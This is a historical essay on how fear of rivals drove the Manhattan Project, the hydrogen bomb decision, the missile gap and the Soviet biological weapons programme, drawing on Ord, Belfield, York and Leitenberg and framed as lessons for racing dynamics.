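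The Frisch–Peierls memorandum greatly underestimated how much enriched uranium a bomb needed (the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms), but it made a bomb look practical. A British committee developed the case in its MAUD report of July 1941, which put the cost of a suitable plant at $20 million. The American plants eventually cost more than 40 times as much. The head of the American committee filed the report away, and his scientists did not learn of it until Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to ask why nobody had answered. Roosevelt approved a serious programme that October. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three.

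Fear of Germany led to a crash programme only once American officials also had reason to think a bomb was feasible. They had heard the warning for two years and done little about it. Their belief that a bomb was feasible rested partly on estimates that were far too optimistic.

### What Germany did

Germany began with more political support for nuclear research than the United States had. By July 1940 its physicists understood that plutonium, an element made in reactors, might be used in a bomb. In April 1942 their experimental reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. This was good evidence that a self-sustaining reaction was within reach, but they did not use it to ask for a much larger programme.

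Hitler decided against such a programme that June. Haydn Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Materials and workers were scarce. Werner Heisenberg, the project's principal scientist, could not guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere.

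The evidence for this last reason is thin and comes from Speer's later recollections, which Ord quotes. Speer recalled that Heisenberg had given no final answer when asked whether a fission reaction would stay under control or might continue as a chain reaction. He also recalled that Hitler already saw little profit in the research and joked that the scientists might one day set the globe on fire. The practical objections were enough to explain the decision.

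The Nazis had also driven out many of the people who could have built a German bomb. Half of the German nuclear physicists who had published before 1933 emigrated. Jewish refugees made up a notable share of the scientists on the American project, and *The atomic bomb* (2026) says their presence gave the work a strong moral and emotional dimension. For them, a German victory would have meant much more than the defeat of their adopted country.

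The Americans knew very little about the German programme. In late 1942 they feared that Germany might have had a working reactor for years and might be storing radioactive material to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 some of the leading atomic scientists were frightened enough to begin theoretical work on such poisons. They worked out which substances were easiest to make and most readily absorbed by human organs, and how best to spread them. The research ended when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack. A mistaken belief about a rival had led the scientists to start developing something dangerous. Ord contrasts this with the suggestion of Armstrong and colleagues that sharing information makes races riskier, since here the danger came from having too little information.

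### The risk of igniting the atmosphere

In July 1942 Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, met a small group of theorists in Berkeley. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they included Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. They discussed whether the heat of a fission bomb could make the light nuclei in a tank of heavy hydrogen join together, or fuse, and release energy. Teller asked whether the same heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction would spread around the world.

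Oppenheimer travelled by train to raise the question with his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer thought they would need further experiments to rule out the danger. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely.

The calculation compares two rates, because the reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than X-rays carry it away. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide very hard. Each fusion releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts, which the fragments pass to other nuclei in collisions. But the hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and these escape because air is transparent to them. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor", and at any value above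 1 the reaction dies out.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in LA-602, a secret report of August 1946. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming the highest chance of fusion that the size of the nuclei allowed. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though the margin shrank as the temperature rose. According to the abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs far larger than those under consideration could reach the temperatures in question. Even with a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, a further loss of energy from electrons to light would stop the reaction.

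Konopinski and his colleagues were less confident at the end of their report than at the start. They allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge, another American nuclear laboratory, measured the fusion rates and found them lower than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the physicists directly why the measurements were wanted.

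LA-602 dates from a year after the first atomic test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July 1945, so it is not evidence of how sure people were that morning that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe says he was completely certain. He was more cautious soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee, as Time reported, that igniting the air or sea "seems extremely unlikely". Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions involved longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so this comparison supported his case. James Conant, a senior official who watched the test, wrote that the length of the flash made him think for an instant that the atmosphere had caught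 fire. These statements suggest that the physicists had good theoretical grounds for thinking ignition very unlikely but lacked the data to rule it out.

The best-known estimate of the risk comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's magazine interview with Compton, published in 1959. In Horgan's summary, Compton approved the test after calculating that the chance of catastrophe was slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says Compton decided to go ahead only if the chance was below three in one million, which is a limit rather than an estimate and is nine times as high. Bethe later wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Since both numbers come from one article published fourteen years after the test, neither is good evidence of what anybody calculated in 1945.

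Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, the opposite of "Better dead than Red". In the race models' terms, his enmity was far below 1. If the limit of three in a million was genuine, and he expected the bomb to reduce the chance of a Nazi victory by one percentage point, he would have considered the end of mankind more than 3,000 times as bad as Nazi rule.

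His principle never required delaying the project, however. Nautilus reports that he and Oppenheimer decided, because of the German threat, to press ahead with the bomb while they tried to quantify the risk. A few theorists could do the calculations on paper without holding anyone up. We therefore don't know how long a delay the project's leaders would have accepted if the results had been less reassuring. Stopping would not have removed the danger either, because if Teller had been right, a German bomb could also have ignited the air.

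Ord gives the scientists credit for taking the question seriously but doubts that they handled it well enough. Secrecy ruled out external review, and the people checking whether the bomb was safe to build wanted it for their country. He suggests that a second team could have repeated the work independently, and that a "red team" could have looked for the best arguments against going ahead. He also compares the calculation with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which an American hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. The comparison is imperfect, since the Bravo designers were making a best estimate, while LA-602 exaggerated the danger on purpose. But exaggerating the known reactions doesn't protect against one that everybody has overlooked, and the Bravo designers' mistake was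 to overlook a reaction.

Fermi's team built the first reactor inside Chicago and gave the city's residents no say in the experiment. After the reactor sustained a chain reaction in December 1942, Szilard told Fermi that the day would go down as a black one in human history. Building it in a city suggests haste, but it does not prove that fear of Germany made the team less careful, since Fermi may simply have trusted his calculations.

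### Keeping out the Soviet Union

The United States and Britain pooled their work on the bomb but did not tell the Soviet Union, their ally against Germany. By 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr worried that this secrecy would lead to an arms race. He proposed sharing the weapon with the Soviets before anyone used it, so that they would become partners in a new international order.

In Ord's account, Bohr convinced Roosevelt of his plan, and Roosevelt sent him to persuade Winston Churchill. Churchill rejected it out of hand because he opposed any public concession by the United States and Britain, especially to the Soviets. Roosevelt did not go ahead without Churchill, so Roosevelt's support may have been weaker than Bohr hoped. The plan needed both leaders, so either could veto it. If the plan was good, Churchill's veto was an example of the unilateralist's curse.

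Secrecy did not stop the Soviets from learning about the bomb projects. John Cairncross, a British official who spied for Moscow, sent a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, and by early 1942 the Soviets knew that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb. Soviet spies also learned that the United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium. By the end of the war the two countries controlled about 90 per cent of the high-grade ore. The purchases gave Moscow evidence that its allies were acting against it, much as the British navy had alarmed Germans before 1914.

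The Soviet Union knew about the American project but did not immediately race to match it. The German invasion had made nuclear research a low priority, and in 1943 the Soviet programme employed about 20 scientists. *The atomic bomb* dates Stalin's order for a rapid expansion to after the Potsdam Conference of July and August 1945.

Ord thinks that, in hindsight, Bohr's plan had little downside, since Soviet spies already had the secrets Churchill wanted to protect. He admits that it might not have prevented the Cold War, and that it is unclear whether it was a good idea given what was known in 1944. An agreement also might not have lasted. A study of the years 1944 to 1951, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), found that radical schemes for international control could win broad support, but this support could be "tenuous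 and cynical".

### After the German threat had gone

Late in the war, the Americans sent an intelligence mission called Alsos into Europe to find out how far Germany had got with building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 it was clear that the Germans had abandoned the effort.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, came to Los Alamos from Britain to help deter Germany. When he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, he asked to leave. Belfield quotes the nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg as saying that Rotblat was the only scientist to resign for this reason. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. They evidently thought that others might follow him, but a reader of Belfield's essay objects that everyone at Los Alamos had access to the same information. If so, ignorance does not explain why the others stayed.

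The most obvious reason the bomb project continued is the war with Japan, which went on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The main argument for dropping the bomb was that an invasion would kill far more people. This was a new purpose for scientists who had wanted a bomb to deter another country from using one, since Japan had no bomb and only a small nuclear programme. Many were uneasy about it. In July, Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Harry Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender on terms it fully understood before he used the bomb, and to consider the arms race that might follow. The petition went through James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state and opposed it, and it never reached Truman.

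Momentum affected the officials. By Szilard's account, Byrnes had told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. The scientists had worked on the bomb for years, and by the time of the Alsos findings they were less than a year from finishing. They also had little practice in discussing its purpose. In 1941 Vannevar Bush, a senior science official, had passed on Roosevelt's decision that they should not discuss policy, and in 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, fired many of those who had signed Szilard's petition.

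Some officials wanted the bomb to strengthen the American position against the Soviet Union, but this motive poorly explains the behaviour of most of the scientists. Wiescher and Langanke note that most of the physicists returned to their universities after the war, which would be odd if they had stayed at Los Alamos to hold off the Soviets. Their return fits better if they had stayed out of curiosity, because by then they knew that the bomb worked, and it fits equally well if they had stayed because of the war with Japan. Japan surrendered only a month after Trinity, so we cannot tell from the timing of the departures which of these two motives mattered more.

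Fear of Germany was necessary to start the bomb project, but by 1944 the work could be finished without it. People had other reasons to continue, and most did not have to decide again whether to take part.

### Was the fear a mistake?

Belfield thinks that the scientists made an honest but terrible mistake. He argues that the United States was not in a race, and that the scientists' work mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. At its peak the project used 0.4 per cent of national income, which the government would have struggled to justify in peacetime, and the Soviets needed stolen American secrets to catch up within four years. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin died in 1953, international control might have had much better prospects. Belfield wrote this as a warning to AI researchers, two years before an American government commission called for a Manhattan Project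 for AI.

*Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, an online essay, suggests that without the Manhattan Project the weapon would have come several years later and probably in several countries at once. This cannot be verified, but if it is right, a delay might have replaced the American monopoly with a race between evenly matched countries. The formal models disagree about whether a close race is safer than one with a clear leader.

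Ord defends the decision to race. Germans had discovered fission and had an early, secret programme. They also had the industrial capacity, since they spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. They lacked enough outstanding scientists and a decision to go ahead, but outsiders could not be sure of either weakness. The American effort probably made a German bomb slightly more likely, because signs of it sped up German work a little. But the scientists most feared that Hitler alone would have the bomb, and building their own was a reasonable way to prevent that. Given what they knew between 1939 and 1942, a fairly small chance of that outcome would have justified the project.

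Belfield largely accepts this. When a reader accused him of hindsight bias, he replied that the decisions of those years were defensible. What troubles him is that nobody learned the truth in 1942 or 1943, and that the work carried on when they did learn it. Another reader complained that he had picked cases in which people overestimated their enemies. Belfield answered that he was telling a cautionary tale and did not claim that such mistakes were the rule. (American officials made the opposite one after the war, when they expected the Soviets to need a decade to build a bomb.)

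His advice is to make sure that a rival is racing before joining in. The United States made no great effort to check until very late in the war. Ord's account suggests that the advice is hard to follow. Before 1942, better intelligence would probably have sped the Americans up, because the Germans were working on a bomb. And if the Germans had learned in 1942 how much the Americans were doing, they would very likely have expanded their programme instead of shelving it. An open exchange of information that year could therefore have created the race that the Americans already believed they were in. Spying on Germany would have carried less of that risk, but it could have stopped the American project only if its leaders were willing to stop.

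## The hydrogen bomb and the missile gap, 1949–1961

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. The physicist Herbert York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that most American atomic scientists had expected a Soviet bomb within four or five years of the end of the war. But many officials had forgotten this forecast or never heard it, and nearly everyone was surprised. Within weeks a small group of scientists and politicians was calling for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use a fission bomb to ignite heavy hydrogen and release up to 1,000 times as much energy as the bombs of 1945.

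### The scientists' advice

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, put the question to its scientific advisers. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. None of the eight members present supported an all-out effort to build the Super, but in their report they asked for more atomic weapons for the battlefield and backed research on using a little fusion to make fission bombs more efficient. They objected to the Super because its explosive power had no upper limit. Once a fission bomb could ignite the fuel, designers could make the explosion larger just by adding more deuterium, which is cheap.

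Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever anyone else did. They thought that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could retaliate against a Soviet Super with its existing stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon.

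Fermi and Rabi thought such a pledge could work without inspectors. The committee had found that no experiment short of a full test would show whether a design worked. A country that wanted a hydrogen bomb it could rely on would therefore have to explode one, and other countries would probably notice.

The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949) shows that three of the five commissioners advised President Truman against building the weapon. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and to build the Super if that failed. Henry Smyth, one of the three opposed, pointed out that it would be easier to reverse a decision to hold back than a decision to go ahead. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Strauss worried that a reversal at a tense moment would look like a declaration of hostile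 intent.

### "If it can be built, they will build it"

Edward Teller had been the Super's leading advocate for years, and Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, joined him in pressing for it after the Soviet test. York summarises the advocates' view: a Soviet hydrogen bomb was only a matter of time, and an America without one would be a second-class power at best. Strauss gave Truman his reasons as a numbered list. Combined with what the military and Congress told the president, they make an argument with five premises:

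1. A hydrogen bomb can probably be built.
2. The Soviet Union is able to build it.
3. The Soviet Union will build it whatever the United States does.
4. If only the Soviet Union had it, the United States might not survive.
5. If the United States waits for evidence of a Soviet bomb, it will be too late to catch up.

Hardly anyone disputed that the bomb was feasible. Strauss put the chance of success at better than even and thought development might take two years. Oppenheimer's committee put the chance of success within five years at better than even. Both were judging an approach that turned out not to work. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, quotes Hans Bethe's remark that by 1950 theorists had found every important point of the programme to be wrong. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam did not find a workable design until 1951.

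Most of those involved also accepted that the Soviet Union could build the weapon, though Oppenheimer's committee doubted that it would do so within ten years. The commissioners thought it would take about as long as the United States.

Strauss argued that "a government of atheists" would not give up the weapon for moral reasons, and that a Soviet project might already be well advanced. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) simply asserted that American restraint would not stop others from developing the weapon. None of them had evidence of a Soviet programme. According to Holloway, the United States had no information about one before August 1953.

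In a letter to Truman, Senator Brien McMahon made the fullest case that national survival was at stake. He calculated that it would take 143 ordinary atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one Super might destroy. He also accused the scientists of contradicting themselves by calling the Super uniquely terrible while saying that ordinary bombs were an adequate answer to it.

Their position is more consistent than McMahon allowed, because a country that can already destroy its enemy's main cities may gain little by being able to destroy a larger area. McMahon gave the size of Moscow as about 120 square miles, and by his own ratio about 18 ordinary bombs could have covered it. But he also argued that an attacker who used a few Supers on cities would have hundreds of atomic bombs left for the airfields from which the victim might retaliate. If that was right, the American stockpile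 might not deter an attack.

McMahon agreed with his opponents that arms races lead to war, and that Western civilisation might crumble whoever won. He still wanted to race because he thought a Soviet lead made catastrophe "all but certain", while an American lead left some chance of escape. The scientists wrote mainly about the danger to humanity, while McMahon compared the risks to his own country's survival from racing and from falling behind.

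The advocates gave the least attention to whether the United States could wait. McMahon doubted that monitoring instruments would recognise a Soviet fusion test. He also saw little use in learning that the Soviet Union was close to success if the United States was too far behind to respond.

Truman decided on 31 January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. According to R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who worked on the question, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could do it, heard that they could, and replied that there was no choice. He announced publicly that work on the weapon would "continue" until the world had a satisfactory plan for controlling atomic energy (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman Library, 1950). He did not first make the secret approach to Moscow that Dean and Strauss had suggested.

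### What the Soviet Union was doing

The advocates had guessed correctly that there was a Soviet programme. German Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* reconstructs its history from Russian archives. A small group of theorists began work in 1946. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of American ideas for the Super. Stalin and his colleagues took this as a sign that the United States might be making great progress, and in June they ordered work on a hydrogen bomb.

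At the time, the American work was a low-priority theoretical study. Soviet leaders therefore overestimated their rival's progress, as American scientists had done with Germany, even though the Soviets had much better information, including the actual American plans. The plans also misled Soviet scientists, who kept trying to make the unworkable American design succeed until early 1954.

American decisions affected the pace of Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb. In June 1949 a conference of Soviet weapons scientists recommended how to organise further work, but Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the programme, made no new administrative decisions about the project until the day of Truman's announcement. Four days later a high-level committee discussed the hydrogen bomb. Goncharov recounts in *The Race Accelerates* that the Soviet government ordered a one-megaton weapon, equivalent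 to a million tons of TNT, on 26 February 1950.

The Soviet programme also had its own motives. In July 1950 its scientists considered a very powerful fission bomb, which calculations showed was fully competitive with their first hydrogen design. They decided it could not replace the hydrogen bomb, partly because they wanted to show that they could harness the energy of light elements. AIP's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* quotes Andrei Sakharov, who invented the main features of that first design, as having an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable".

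Sakharov later became a dissident and had no reason to flatter the Soviet leadership. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way. He knew the programme well, but he was a junior scientist in 1949 and did not see how Stalin made such decisions. His judgment is consistent with work having been under way since 1948. It does not show how fast that work would have gone without an American programme to compete with, and Holloway concludes that Truman's decision and two later American tests all made the Soviet work more urgent.

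### Could the United States have waited?

York, who had helped develop American nuclear weapons, accepted for the sake of argument that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. He then asked how far behind the United States would have fallen. The main tests were as follows.

| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | Hydrogen bomb design, too cumbersome to be a practical weapon |
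| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Fission bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | RDS-6s ("Joe 4") | 400 kilotons | Bomb partly powered by fusion, small enough for an aircraft |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Castle Bravo | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb, readily adaptable for aircraft |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | Hydrogen bomb, dropped from an aircraft |

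The yields of the two Soviet bombs come from *The Soviet Response*, which notes that the 1953 device, unlike Mike, was a usable weapon. But the 1953 design could not be scaled up indefinitely, and the device yielded no more than the American fission bomb King.

In York's "worst plausible" alternative, the United States forgoes the Super in 1950, and the Soviet Union still tests one in November 1955. Fallout from the 1953 Soviet test would have revealed that it involved fusion, and the Americans would then have started a crash programme. If they had taken as long as they did after Truman's decision, they would have tested a hydrogen bomb in about April 1956. York thought they would probably have been quicker, since they would have had better computers and the results of the research that Oppenheimer's committee supported. A gap of a few months would have mattered little, because turning a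 successful test into a large stock of weapons usually takes years. Meanwhile, the United States would have had hundreds of atomic bombs and could also have had King.

York thought it more likely that the Soviet programme would have been slower. He expected that the Soviets would have got their first clue that much larger explosions were possible from an American test, so their hydrogen bomb would have come after the American one. He also suggested that Soviet scientists may have learned useful details from Mike's fallout, but Goncharov's evidence from the Russian archives is that they learned nothing of interest from Mike. Bravo did help them, by convincing them that a better method existed. Since they had just abandoned the old American approach, they concluded that the answer must be a two-stage bomb, and they worked out the key idea within weeks.

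However, they had been looking for a two-stage design since 1952 and might have found one anyway. York's prediction of a long delay is therefore uncertain, but his worst case does not depend on it. The worst case does assume that the Americans would have found Teller and Ulam's idea in time. The two men actually found it while preparing a test that the government had added in response to the first Soviet bomb.

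Jervis thought the dispute was about whether America had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. York's dates suggest that it did, though nobody in 1949 could have known them, and Strauss had reason to fear that a Soviet project was years ahead. The case for building at once was weakest in its argument against waiting, because theoretical research and close monitoring of Soviet tests would have guarded against much of the danger without a crash programme. In 1952 a State Department panel under Oppenheimer suggested postponing the Mike test and exploring an agreement not to test hydrogen bombs, but the government went ahead with the test.

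York put the chance that restraint would have led to a treaty at much less than even, but he thought that chance was worth a small risk because the benefit would have been so great.

### Castle Bravo

Castle Bravo's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how the lithium would react. Fallout reached inhabited islands in the Marshalls. The test organisers had not moved the islanders in advance and evacuated them only two or three days later. Fallout also fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

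Oppenheimer's committee had warned in 1949 that theory would be an unreliable guide to how such a weapon behaved. Tests are partly meant to reveal mistakes, so a surprising result does not by itself show that the designers were rushing. But York notes that they began work on Bravo before Mike had exploded, and they did not establish how the more common form of lithium reacts with fast neutrons, which they could have investigated in a laboratory. It is hard to say whether a slower programme would have investigated it, since the designers did not realise that they needed to.

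More caution about fallout would have protected people even from a mistake that nobody foresaw. The Soviet designers took a precaution of this kind in 1955, when they replaced some of the fuel in their first true hydrogen bomb with inert material. Goncharov reports that they did this to make the test safer for the population, that it cut the yield by about half, and that the result was within about 10 per cent of the prediction. The test still proved that the design worked, so the designers gave up very little for the extra safety. Even so, the shock wave killed a soldier and a small girl, as Sakharov recalled in his memoirs.

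### The missile gap

By the late 1950s both countries had hydrogen bombs, and American fears had turned to the missiles that could deliver them. In 1957 President Eisenhower asked a committee under H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer, to study how to protect civilians from nuclear attack. The committee extended the study to all of American defence. It finished its report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, that November, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

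The Gaither report warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. It proposed spending about $44 billion over five years, about half of it on fallout shelters. William Foster, one of the committee's directors, had been acting secretary of defence earlier in the decade. In a letter he wrote in that role, since published by the State Department, he said that a Soviet lead in deliverable hydrogen bombs "would be disastrous". The report made much the same argument about missiles, and its warning about the bombers repeated McMahon's fear that an attacker could destroy the means of retaliation.

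Intelligence forecasts seemed to confirm the danger. According to a 1958 estimate, since declassified, Soviet industry could produce a force of 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962 if the government gave missiles very high priority. Politicians and journalists often treated this estimate of capability as a prediction. The hydrogen bomb's advocates had likewise assumed that the Soviet Union would build what it could.

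The forecasts fell sharply when satellites began to photograph more of the Soviet Union. In June 1961 the official estimate was 50 to 100 launchers, and by September it was 10 to 25. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, gives the actual number as four in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). The United States had about 40. The first Soviet missile was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, so Nikita Khrushchev had chosen to wait for better ones.

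Ellsberg had visited the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and long-range missiles, only weeks before he saw the new estimate. Its commander, General Thomas Power, believed the Soviet Union already had about 1,000 missiles. Ellsberg thought the real number undermined the forecasts and also meant that the Soviet leaders were probably not planning a surprise attack, because a government planning one would have built far more missiles when it had the chance. He found that his colleagues, who had spent years studying how to prevent such an attack, changed their views very little.

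Like the atomic bomb programme, the missile build-up outlasted the fear that had helped to start it. John Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, but Kennedy still went on to ask Congress early that year for more missiles and submarines. By 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos. There was a reasonable case for having some of these weapons regardless of what the Soviet Union had. Missiles in silos and submarines are harder to destroy than bombers on an airfield, so a president who has them can wait before retaliating. But that does not explain why the country needed so many.

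### The price of being ready

Fear of a surprise attack also led the United States to make its weapons easier to fire. An attack might kill the president or cut his communications, and declassified instructions confirm that in the late 1950s Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. Radio contact between Washington and the Pacific failed for part of most days, and Ellsberg learned in 1960 that the American commander there had given similar authority to some subordinates.

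Letting officers use nuclear weapons on their own authority made it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by destroying Washington. It also meant that a false report during a radio failure could start a nuclear war without the president's knowledge. As in the unilateralist's curse, each additional officer who could act alone added to the risk. Ellsberg told Kennedy's staff about the arrangement in 1961, and Kennedy left it in place.

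By 1960 Strategic Air Command also kept a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes, and in 1961 Kennedy raised the share to half. Other bombers were in the air with hydrogen bombs on board. One of these planes broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and dropped two bombs. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding.

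Coded locks could have stopped an officer from firing a weapon without permission. Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, after most of the alarm about the missile gap had passed. Many officers disliked the locks because a lost code or a broken radio might prevent retaliation. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to all zeros until 1977, though the Air Force disputed this.

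### Who gained from the alarm

The Air Force had the most to gain from a missile gap, since it would operate most of the new missiles, and its estimates of Soviet strength were usually the highest. The Army and the Navy, which competed with it for money, tended to give lower estimates. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who was among the most outspoken about the gap, got some of his figures from an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile. The gap also gave Kennedy a campaign issue.

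None of this proves they were lying. Power's estimate was far too high, but he gave it in private to an analyst with a security clearance, which suggests he believed it. Historians disagree about how much Kennedy had learned from official briefings before the election. Secret spy-plane photographs gave Eisenhower good reason to doubt the gap, but he would not publish them, so voters could not judge the claim for themselves.

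Khrushchev also encouraged the alarm by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The bluff made his country look stronger for a few years, but it gave the United States a reason to build a much larger force, which the Soviet Union then had to match.

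## The Soviet biological weapons programme, 1972–1992

In 1950 Truman would not hold back from the hydrogen bomb while the Soviet Union might be building one. On 25 November 1969, by contrast, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. These weapons use living microorganisms to sicken or kill people, animals or crops. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced programmes by then. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning such weapons, but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

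### Why Nixon gave them up

The Vietnam War had drawn public criticism to American chemical and biological weapons, and in April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review because he expected more criticism. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified papers, shows that the biologist Matthew Meselson also lobbied from outside the government. He sent Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who was now Nixon's national security adviser, studies arguing that the weapons carried high risks and had little use.

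The staff of the National Security Council came to much the same view in a summary of October 1969. They wrote that a small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but that nobody could reliably predict or confine the effects. If an enemy used germs, the United States might take so long to notice and reply in kind that the reply would achieve nothing. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably make germs redundant. The agents also decayed, and replacing them cost $800,000 a year for wheat rust alone. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping the full arsenal.

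In public, Nixon spoke of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". In his newspaper column *Iraqi Germs Cannot Be Ignored*, Safire, who drafted the announcement, remembers Nixon saying more bluntly in private, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Safire was writing decades later, but the remark fits the staff papers. Hardly anyone in the American government seems to have thought that the country's survival depended on germ weapons.

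Nixon let some of the research continue. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) confined it to defensive purposes, but allowed scientists to study offensive uses where they needed to know what to defend against. A laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine does much of the same work as one that grows it for a bomb. Jervis's second condition, that an observer can tell attacking forces from defending ones, was therefore unmet from the start.

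### A treaty without inspections

Britain had also given up its biological weapons, and in August 1969 it proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. Its draft prohibited research and allowed inspectors to visit suspected sites. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then worked out the final wording with the United States. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the two governments removed both the research ban and the inspections. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring the weapons, but gives nobody the right to check whether they comply. Governments signed it in April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975.

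At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, its Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the country's offensive programme. Nixon's renunciation may have helped bring Soviet leaders to negotiate and sign the treaty, but it did not persuade them to give up the programme.

The expanded programme included facilities in three ministries and a new organisation, Biopreparat, which was civilian in name only. CISSM, Leitenberg's research centre at the University of Maryland, describes Biopreparat's secret task as using genetic engineering to make germs that had never existed in nature. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites in all. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war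 with the United States.

Soviet scientists tried to produce germs that antibiotics could not kill and standard tests could not identify. Progress was slow. By 1990 they had tested 13 agents for use as weapons, but the stockpile still consisted of strains without genetic modifications.

American openness helped the Soviet programme somewhat. In the 1970s the United States declassified many papers from its own old programme, and one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas.

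### The belief that the Americans were cheating

Soviet officials had some reason to doubt that the United States had stopped its offensive biological programme. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological work. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the programme was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before the Central Committee approved the expansion.

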